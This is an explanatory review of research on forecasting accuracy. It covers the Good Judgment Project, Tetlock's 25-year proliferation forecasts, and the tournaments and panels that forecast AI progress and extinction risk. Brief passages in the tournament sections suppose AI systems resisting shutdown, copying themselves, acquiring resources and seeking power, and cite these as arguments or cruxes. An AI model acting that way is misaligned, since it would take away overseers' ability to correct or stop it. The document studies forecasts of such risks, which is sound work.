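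The project also tried what it called tracking, which meant putting the best 60 forecasters of the first season, the top 2%, into five elite teams for the second. These were the original superforecasters, and they scored 0.19 in the middle period. They didn't fall back towards the average, as they should have if their first-season success had been mostly luck. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question while members of ordinary teams made 1.6.

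Tracking is mostly evidence that some people are consistently good at forecasting, not that anyone can learn to be. The researchers had no comparable group of top forecasters working alone, so nobody can say how much working in elite teams added to the members' own talent and effort.

Combining forecasts statistically also improved accuracy. The project's best formula gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts, and usually pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. It beat a simple average of untrained people's forecasts by as much as 60%. An agency that wants better probabilities may therefore gain more from choosing forecasters carefully, letting them talk and combining their answers than from training everyone.

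Frequent updating had the strongest link with accuracy. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, reports on 743 people who took part in both of the first two seasons. Better scores had a correlation of 0.17 with training, 0.30 with teamwork and 0.49 with updating. But people who update have seen more news, and the link between updating and accuracy disappeared when the researchers counted only each person's first forecast on a question.

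### Does the result hold up?

The volunteers were unusually good at resisting tempting wrong answers, averaging 2.10 on a three-question test, close to the 2.18 of students at MIT. They were also unusually willing to spend months forecasting for little money. Busy officials might learn less from the same hour of training, or more if they start out as worse forecasters.

Only about 7% of people left during the first season and 3% during the second, but more than a third of the first year's participants did not return for the next. The requirement to answer more than 30 questions is a bigger worry. Training led people to attempt fewer questions in the first season, so the requirement may have removed different kinds of people from the trained and untrained groups. The nine groups began with 177 people on average, but the comparison of people working alone includes only 152 untrained forecasters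 and 119 with probability training. Mellers and colleagues also analysed nearly everyone who started that season and still found that training helped.

Why the training helped is less clear. The control group received no lesson, so some of the benefit could have come from trainees feeling that someone expected them to take care. The scenario module taught rather different things and did about as well among people working alone. But training still had an effect after the researchers adjusted for when people made their first forecast and how often they updated.

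In the fourth season, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. They cited a comparison class in only 580 of 6,714 explanations. When they did, their average score was 0.17, much better than the 0.37 they averaged when they ticked no box. None of the four political principles was associated with better accuracy. But forecasters chose when to use a comparison class, so perhaps better forecasters used them more often, or forecasters used them where good ones were easy to find.

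The training may have worked differently from how its designers intended. They wanted to reduce bias, meaning errors that lean consistently in one direction. A later analysis, which one of the researchers describes in INSEAD Knowledge, found that training mainly reduced noise, the random scatter in people's judgements, and that only teamwork reduced bias.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a re-analysis, casts more doubt on the result. It used a language model to score the reasons that forecasters gave in writing, comparing 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones from the second, third and fourth seasons. The trained newcomers wrote more and used more facts and statistics, as the module had taught them to, but the two groups' accuracy differed by only 0.01 standard deviations.

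Chang and colleagues also report weaker results for newcomers, who improved by 10%, 3% and 7% in those three seasons, though none of these gains was statistically significant on its own. Returning forecasters improved by 13% in the second season and 9% in the third. They may have benefited from repeating the training, or people it suited may have been more likely to come back.

The training could still be useful despite the re-analysis, which leaves out the first season, when everyone was new and the benefit was clear. With about 200 people in each group, the re-analysis also can't rule out a benefit of up to roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The newcomers in the older study gained about 0.3 standard deviations on average, so the two results are not far apart. Together, they suggest that an hour of training helps a little, but less reliably than the headline figure implies. They also suggest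 that an organisation shouldn't judge a course by whether its staff write better-argued memos afterwards.

### Later trials

More recent work has tested the people the tournaments were meant to help. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were heavily overconfident and especially prone to believing false claims. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) adds that this was true of civilians and military officers, men and women, Americans and non-Americans. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. These results are good evidence that overconfidence isn't confined to amateurs and that some of it is easy to correct, but they don't show that the officials went on to make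 better decisions.

Another trial shows how narrow an improvement can be. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practised with answers from an AI system that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw cautious probabilities, another saw probabilities that matched the system's accuracy and were usually close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only yes-or-no answers.

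Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. But the group did not improve more than the others at telling the cells apart. People seem to have learned mainly to be less sure of themselves, which helps those who are usually too sure but not those who already hedge everything.

Very few trials test whether training affects later decisions. In "Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field" (2019), Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge trained 290 graduate students to resist confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Some took the training before working on a business case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, and others took it afterwards. Those who had trained first were less likely to choose the inferior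 option that fitted the obvious hypothesis. The students didn't know that the case was a test, which makes the result more convincing, but it was a classroom exercise with a known right answer.

### From three months to thirty years

In the tournaments, people who did well on short questions also tended to do well on longer ones, and on different regions and types of question. But a long question lasted about a year, and everyone received regular scores, which people forecasting what effects AI will have in 2050 won't get.

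The advice to use comparison classes has the best evidence behind it, but it is also the hardest to follow for the largest questions about AI, because people can't agree on which cases are comparable. The training is a better fit for narrower questions, such as whether a company will release a model by June or a legislature will pass a bill this year. Those forecasts can help people making long-term plans, who may need to know when conditions have changed.

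## Expert forecasts checked after 25 years

In a study much smaller than the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997 how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The forecasts looked as far as 25 years ahead, and the last came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the scores in 2024 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

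The 25-year questions were a sideline to a larger project on forecasts one to five years ahead. Few people expected forecasts that far ahead to show any skill, so the researchers put the questions to small groups and gave them little time.

### The forecasters and their questions

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In 1988, four counted as proliferation specialists because they said nuclear weapons had taken up a good portion of their careers. In 1997, participants were instructed to claim expertise only if they had written articles or other analyses on the subject. Eleven counted as proliferation specialists and nine as border specialists. The generalists were highly educated and worked mainly on other things.

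Each time, forecasters considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries. They gave the probability that each would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a border would move.

To avoid questions that were too hard or too easy, the researchers chose subjects where between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years, and left out countries like Iceland that obviously wouldn't build a nuclear bomb. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could only answer in steps of ten percentage points, so they had to round very small probabilities down to zero, and 65% of their answers were zero.

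The forecasts were cumulative, so the 25-year figure included the risk in the first ten years. The researchers scored each horizon separately with the halved Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 1. Suppose someone in 1988 gave Pakistan a 20% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 80% within 25. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so the first forecast scores 0.2² = 0.04, the second (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and the third (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.

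They also checked whether each person's three answers were consistent. If the risk is constant, a 20% chance over 5 years implies 1 − 0.8² = 36% over 10 years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25. Most people whose first forecast was 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than this. These people may have stuck too closely to their first number, or they may have expected the danger to fade.

### Specialists did better on bombs but not on borders

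By 2022, three of the candidates had declared themselves nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions had ended in a change. The table gives average scores, and the last column shows the score for giving every case the same probability, equal to the share that changed. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that share in advance.

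| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Specialists | Generalists | Same probability for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

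In forecasts checked after 25 years, proliferation specialists had given an average probability of 72% to events that happened and 9% to events that didn't. Generalists had given 52% and 13%. Specialists exaggerated the danger less than generalists did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate it because alarm makes their field look important. When specialists put the chance of proliferation above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

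Accuracy also fell faster on borders, where specialists had no advantage even at five years. The average error grew about 2.5 times as fast per year as it did for proliferation. This is partly because many more borders had changed by year 25, which left more to get wrong, but forecasters also got worse at telling likely cases from unlikely ones. Tetlock and colleagues' *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentators, measures this on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On proliferation, specialists slipped only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25 years, and generalists from 0.93 to 0.89. Both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75 on borders over the same period.

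Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years. At that range a simple average did slightly better than a more elaborate formula, perhaps because most of the disagreement between forecasters was random error.

The proliferation result is statistically significant, but it rests on less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The main test compared the groups on 126 combinations of candidate, starting year and horizon. Only ten of those ended in a new nuclear power, and they came from three countries, with Pakistan accounting for five. The finding that accuracy lasts longer where specialists start with an advantage is based on a comparison of only two subjects.

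### Why proliferation may be easier to foresee

Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that expertise helps when the causes of an event are regular but not obvious to everyone. A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs certain materials, skills and money, and its leaders must think the weapon is worth the sanctions. Borders, by contrast, change for many unrelated reasons, and few people are experts on the politics of Sudan, Quebec and the Caucasus.

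Poast offers a similar explanation in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*. Nuclear programmes are technical, so someone who follows the news will miss important details and overestimate how easy it is to build a weapon. A well-informed reader is at less of a disadvantage with border disputes.

The forecasts for individual countries partly support this. Generalists gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance of going nuclear within 25 years and Taiwan 7%, while specialists gave them 6% and 1%. Specialists were also more confident about the three countries that did go nuclear. One specialist wrote in 1997 that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them", and named South Asia and North Korea as the exceptions.

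### Scoring a history that didn't happen

The specialists may have been lucky in how events turned out. To test this, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if some outcomes had been different.

The researchers thought Iran was the only country whose nuclear status could plausibly have turned out differently by 2022. Specialists had given it a 52% chance of going nuclear within 25 years, and generalists 46%. Since it didn't, a forecast of 52% scores 0.27 and one of 46% scores 0.21, where lower is better. If it had, the scores would have been 0.23 and 0.29. Changing this one outcome raised the specialists' overall advantage from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed Iran, the advantage would have shrunk to 0.36. The researchers think it would have disappeared if still more countries had followed.

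In 1997, forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists said 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while generalists said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73.

The group that gives a lower probability will always look better if the event doesn't happen and worse if it does. A single outcome can't show whether the specialists judged the risk of war correctly or were lucky. The same is true of people who now disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

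Tetlock and colleagues recommend using a logarithmic score for catastrophes because it penalizes very confident mistakes more heavily. If an event happens, the score is −ln(f), where f is the probability the forecaster gave it, and lower is again better. Someone who gave 1% to a catastrophe that then happens scores 4.6, and someone who gave 6% scores 2.8. Their halved Brier scores are much closer, at 0.98 and 0.88. The logarithmic score gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a disaster, but if the disaster never happens, the person who said 1% still gets the better score.

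### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

In 2019, Muehlhauser tried scoring long-range forecasts that people had already made, so that researchers wouldn't have to wait 25 years for results. His study, for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found that researchers can learn very little from most of these forecasts. Many are too vague to judge, like the 1964 forecast of "high-IQ machines", and for others nobody has the right data.

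Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, or used only words like "possibly" and "likely". If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they were 50% sure of each and a terrible one if they were 90% sure. The forecasts also usually have no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation from the same year, so nobody can tell whether the successful ones were difficult to make. Since few organisers planned to check the results, forecasters had little reason to try hard.

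Even clear forecasts can be graded incorrectly. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study Muehlhauser commissioned, graded at least 400 clear forecasts, treating each as a claim about when something would first happen. One forecast from 1978 said that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The real figure was 58.5%, which is fairly close, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

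He also re-examined a popular claim, which Tetlock had helped to spread, that experts' accuracy falls towards chance after five years. Accuracy did fall in Tetlock's earlier data, but not by much. In an unpublished report from the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters were about as accurate a year before a question closed as they were four months before. Ordinary forecasters were close to chance a year ahead.

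### Other attempts to score long-range forecasts

Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts, and overall accuracy was quite high. But a technology counted as available if any advanced country had a tested prototype, even if no army used it. A list of predicted technologies also can't show which important ones the forecasters missed.

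Earlier studies that Kott and Perconti review gave mixed results. One found that 38 to 39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead were right, but only 14% of longer ones. It counted a forecast as right if the error was within 30% of the horizon, or six years either way on a 20-year forecast. The longer forecasts therefore did worse despite having more leeway. Another study checked predictions made in 1967 for 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields were.

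How accurate a forecaster appears can depend almost entirely on who checks the predictions. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil say that 86% of his predictions came true, but when the programmer Dan Luu checked the same list, he put the figure at 7%. Luu found that well-known futurists generally did badly, especially those who applied one big idea to everything, while people with detailed knowledge of a field did better. But he chose the successful forecasters from memory, so the comparison is weak. Holden Karnofsky, in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, was more impressed by three science fiction writers who made predictions 30 to 50 or more years ahead. Among them, Isaac Asimov got about half of his predictions right, and Robert Heinlein about 35%.

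Language models can reduce the human work this sort of scoring takes. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had models extract and grade the predictions in an article by Asimov. The models gave the same grade as human readers to seven of the ten predictions that both had found. But Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the models' grades closer to the human ones, so the agreement doesn't show that either set of grades is right.

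Some forecasters record their predictions in a form that people can check later. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, with dates up to 2050. Brooks (2019) graded them after the first year and promised to do so every year. Open Philanthropy also scores its own forecasts. Prieto (2022) reports in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that its forecasts with longer horizons had been no less accurate than those with shorter ones, although few ten-year forecasts could have come due by then.

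### How much of this applies to AI

Tetlock and colleagues admit that they made accurate forecasts more likely by asking easy questions in a calm period of history. Borders and nuclear arsenals rarely change, so a forecaster can start from "no change" and look for exceptions. That approach fails for AI capabilities, which have changed a great deal within single years.

Proliferation specialists could also learn from several countries that had built nuclear weapons and from others, such as Brazil and Sweden, that had started programmes and abandoned them. No comparable set of cases exists for AI systems that escape human control. An AI researcher may know a lot about how today's models work without knowing which facts matter for a forecast about 2050.

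The result probably applies better to the slower-moving parts of AI policy. A country's ability to make the most advanced chips in 25 years will depend on factories, suppliers and skilled workers, much as a nuclear programme depends on enriched uranium and engineers. Specialists might well forecast this better than generalists, unless AI itself changes how quickly countries can build that capacity.

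No one knows whether generalists could learn the skill. In their reply to the commentators, Tetlock and colleagues suggest giving some generalists a checklist in a new study running from 2024 to 2049. The checklist would include questions such as whether a country has the means to build a nuclear bomb and whether its leaders think the benefits outweigh the sanctions. They expect it to improve forecasts of nuclear proliferation more than forecasts of border changes. By the same reasoning, a checklist for AI would help only where people already understand the causes fairly well.

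A good forecasting record may not settle the largest questions either. In 1997, the proliferation specialists and the generalists gave almost the same chances of nuclear war: 29% and 30% within 50 years, and 40% and 42% within 100 years. Knowing which group forecast better up to 2022 doesn't help anyone choose between such similar answers. Superforecasters and experts do disagree about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* has begun to compare short-range accuracy with long-range views.

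Officials also need to know what would change the odds. Poast gives the example of the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to major war. His forecast assumed that NATO would dissolve, but NATO expanded, so the forecast's apparent failure doesn't show that his reasoning was wrong. Similarly, a government given a single probability of losing control of AI by 2050 would learn little about whether a licensing law or a treaty would lower it. Forecasters could give separate probabilities with and without the treaty, but only one of those forecasts could ever be checked.

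## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: forecasting AI progress and AI risk

Tetlock also helped run a study in which people who disagreed about AI had to argue with each other before settling on their forecasts. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some of the 172 questions would resolve within about two years, while others were about 2030, 2050 and 2100.

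According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill so that they would converge on good predictions. The organisers also wanted to know whether accuracy on short-term questions would show whom to believe on long-term ones. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which proposes tournaments of this kind, warns that debates about the long term tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

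### Four stages and two kinds of reward

Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's forecasts and arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout. Each team also wrote up its main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

Forecasters can be paid a bonus for accuracy on a question that resolves in two years, but 2100 is too far away for a bonus to motivate them. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which Hadshar explains in an account of the AI forecasts written with the institute. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The closer those predictions were, the higher they scored. For example, someone who thought AI had a 10% chance of causing human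 extinction could say so, but to score well they also had to predict that the typical superforecaster would say 0.4% and the typical expert 3%.

Reciprocal scoring assumes that people who predict others' answers well also predict events well. Some evidence supports this for short-range questions, but nobody knows whether it holds for long-range ones. Superforecasters got higher reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may simply have known what their friends thought.

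### How far apart the groups were on AI

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| AI causes... | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
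| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. In the teams' written arguments, people with low estimates stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. People with higher estimates answered that AI could use biological weapons or attack supply chains, might have reason to prevent humans from shutting it down, and might need to succeed only once.

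The groups agreed more about how to divide resources. Hadshar reports that when participants had to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, perhaps because they thought AI risk was underfunded. When asked in the final survey to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these dangers, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first.

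Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. A reader raised this result in the discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and an employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates.

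### Four months of argument

The institute found that hardly anyone changed their mind, even among the most active participants, who had money to gain from persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the published version of the study, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants were partly looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. This is easier when a forecast can't be checked for decades and forecasters don't risk being embarrassed by the result. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

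Several participants blamed the format. They debated in written comments, often with anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not be typical of their fields. Experts were also much more likely than superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42% versus 9%), and worry about AI is common in that movement.

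The failure to converge makes it hard to believe that the two groups disagreed only because they had never heard each other's reasons, but it doesn't show that argument is useless.

### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems achieved.

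| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had, so anyone who trusted the two groups equally beforehand should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, at least on questions like this one. Multiplying the ratios for all four achievements would give about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because the same general improvement in AI models lay behind all four, and someone who misjudged it once was likely to misjudge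 it every time.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Here the experts were further off than the superforecasters because they had again expected faster change.

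Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

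Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and they did not beat the trend. Taking a median removes errors that point in different directions but not those that most forecasters share, so if nearly everyone underestimates AI progress, the median forecast will be an underestimate too.

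### Accuracy now and opinions about 2100

The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, so accuracy gives little reason to favour either side of the argument about AI risk. Reciprocal scores, which measured how well people predicted others' answers, had earlier seemed to favour the optimists, because high scorers tended to give lower estimates of risk.

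This correlation is between accuracy and opinion, so it doesn't show whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over eighty. Nobody knows yet whose long-range forecasts are right. Skill could carry over even though the correlation is zero, for example if the less accurate forecasters overestimated the risk about as often as they underestimated it. A modest relationship could also have gone unnoticed, because in a group of 169, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction.

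The resolved questions were also a poor test of what people disagree about. Someone could score well by expecting nuclear arsenals to stay much the same, which has little to do with whether an AI system would resist shutdown.

Because the experts did better on AI, it is reasonable to favor their forecasts of AI progress despite the overall result, but a forecast of extinction depends on much more than the speed of progress. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. So even if we correct for the superforecasters expecting AGI too late, their own estimate of the risk is still well below the experts'.

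More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Researchers will then be able to see how forecasters' accuracy over two years relates to their accuracy over eight. Eight years is closer to the horizon planners need, though still far short of 2100.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

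In April and May 2023, the institute ran a follow-up with fewer people and a narrower subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned participants. Because the researchers picked people for their disagreement, the size of the gap between the two groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

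Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, including on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to new attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The discussions may therefore have had even less effect than it seems.

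Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours that he saw no evidence that people would have agreed even after 1,000 hours.

The researchers also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make both groups more worried. Without one, the concerned group would become somewhat less worried, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing.

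But the sceptics thought such a finding had only about a 1% chance. They said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, their estimate without the finding has to satisfy

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%,

which gives x ≈ 0.09%. So sceptics would change their minds a great deal if the finding came, but they expected to reach 2030 believing almost exactly what they had believed before. The best crux would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average.

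Other cruxes differed between the groups. The concerned participants would update on progress in alignment research, or on a war between major powers, which might speed up investment in AI. Sceptics would update if lethal technologies were developed or AI systems sought power in harmful ways. They put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations would shift their views. Both groups would also take notice if people they respected changed their minds.

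The sceptics and the concerned group gave similar answers to some of the largest questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. They differed mainly on timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

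Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of this disagreement to different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants thought of what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. It's hard to see what could happen by 2030 to settle which starting point is better. The answer may not matter for some decisions, since several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% risk and a 25% risk.

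### The panel that keeps asking

Forecasts of AI go out of date quickly, so the institute now repeats its questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and the general public.

The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their forecasts of how much AI will matter by 2040 compared with nine months earlier. They rated it on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

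The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Under the panel's demanding definition, AI would have to beat 90% of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a slightly earlier date, 2047, so they no longer look more cautious than the experts about the speed of progress.

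Their short-range forecasts still lagged behind AI progress. The panel estimated the length of software task, in human expert time, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so plans that allowed until December to prepare for AI that could do three-hour tasks were already out of date.

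### Todd's scorecard

The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has checked a wider range of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Looking back over 18 months, he finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and their overestimates were small.

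Todd predicted faster progress than most of the panel did, but his forecasts were still too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year earlier. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

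The biggest miss was in mathematical research. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The median expert on the institute's panel later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of success by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

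Todd chose which forecasts to check, and some of his own were loose remarks that he graded himself, so his ranking of the groups is less reliable than a tournament's. The direction of the error is much harder to dispute, because the institute found the same direction when it scored forecasts made in 2022. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on GDP and employment by now.

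### Why they expected too little

Part of the explanation is that forecasters tend to start by assuming slow change. That assumption served them well on borders and nuclear weapons, and the no-change rule also did well in the tournament. Most technologies also spread more slowly than their promoters hope, as the climate questions showed. Given this record, a sensible person with no special knowledge of AI would have distrusted forecasts of rapid progress.

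But the habit doesn't explain why people fell behind trends they could see. Todd says progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects it to gain another two points every six months predicts 10% two years after the start, while someone who expects it to keep doubling predicts 32%. The doubling has to stop before the score reaches 100%, but most of the rise can happen before it stops.

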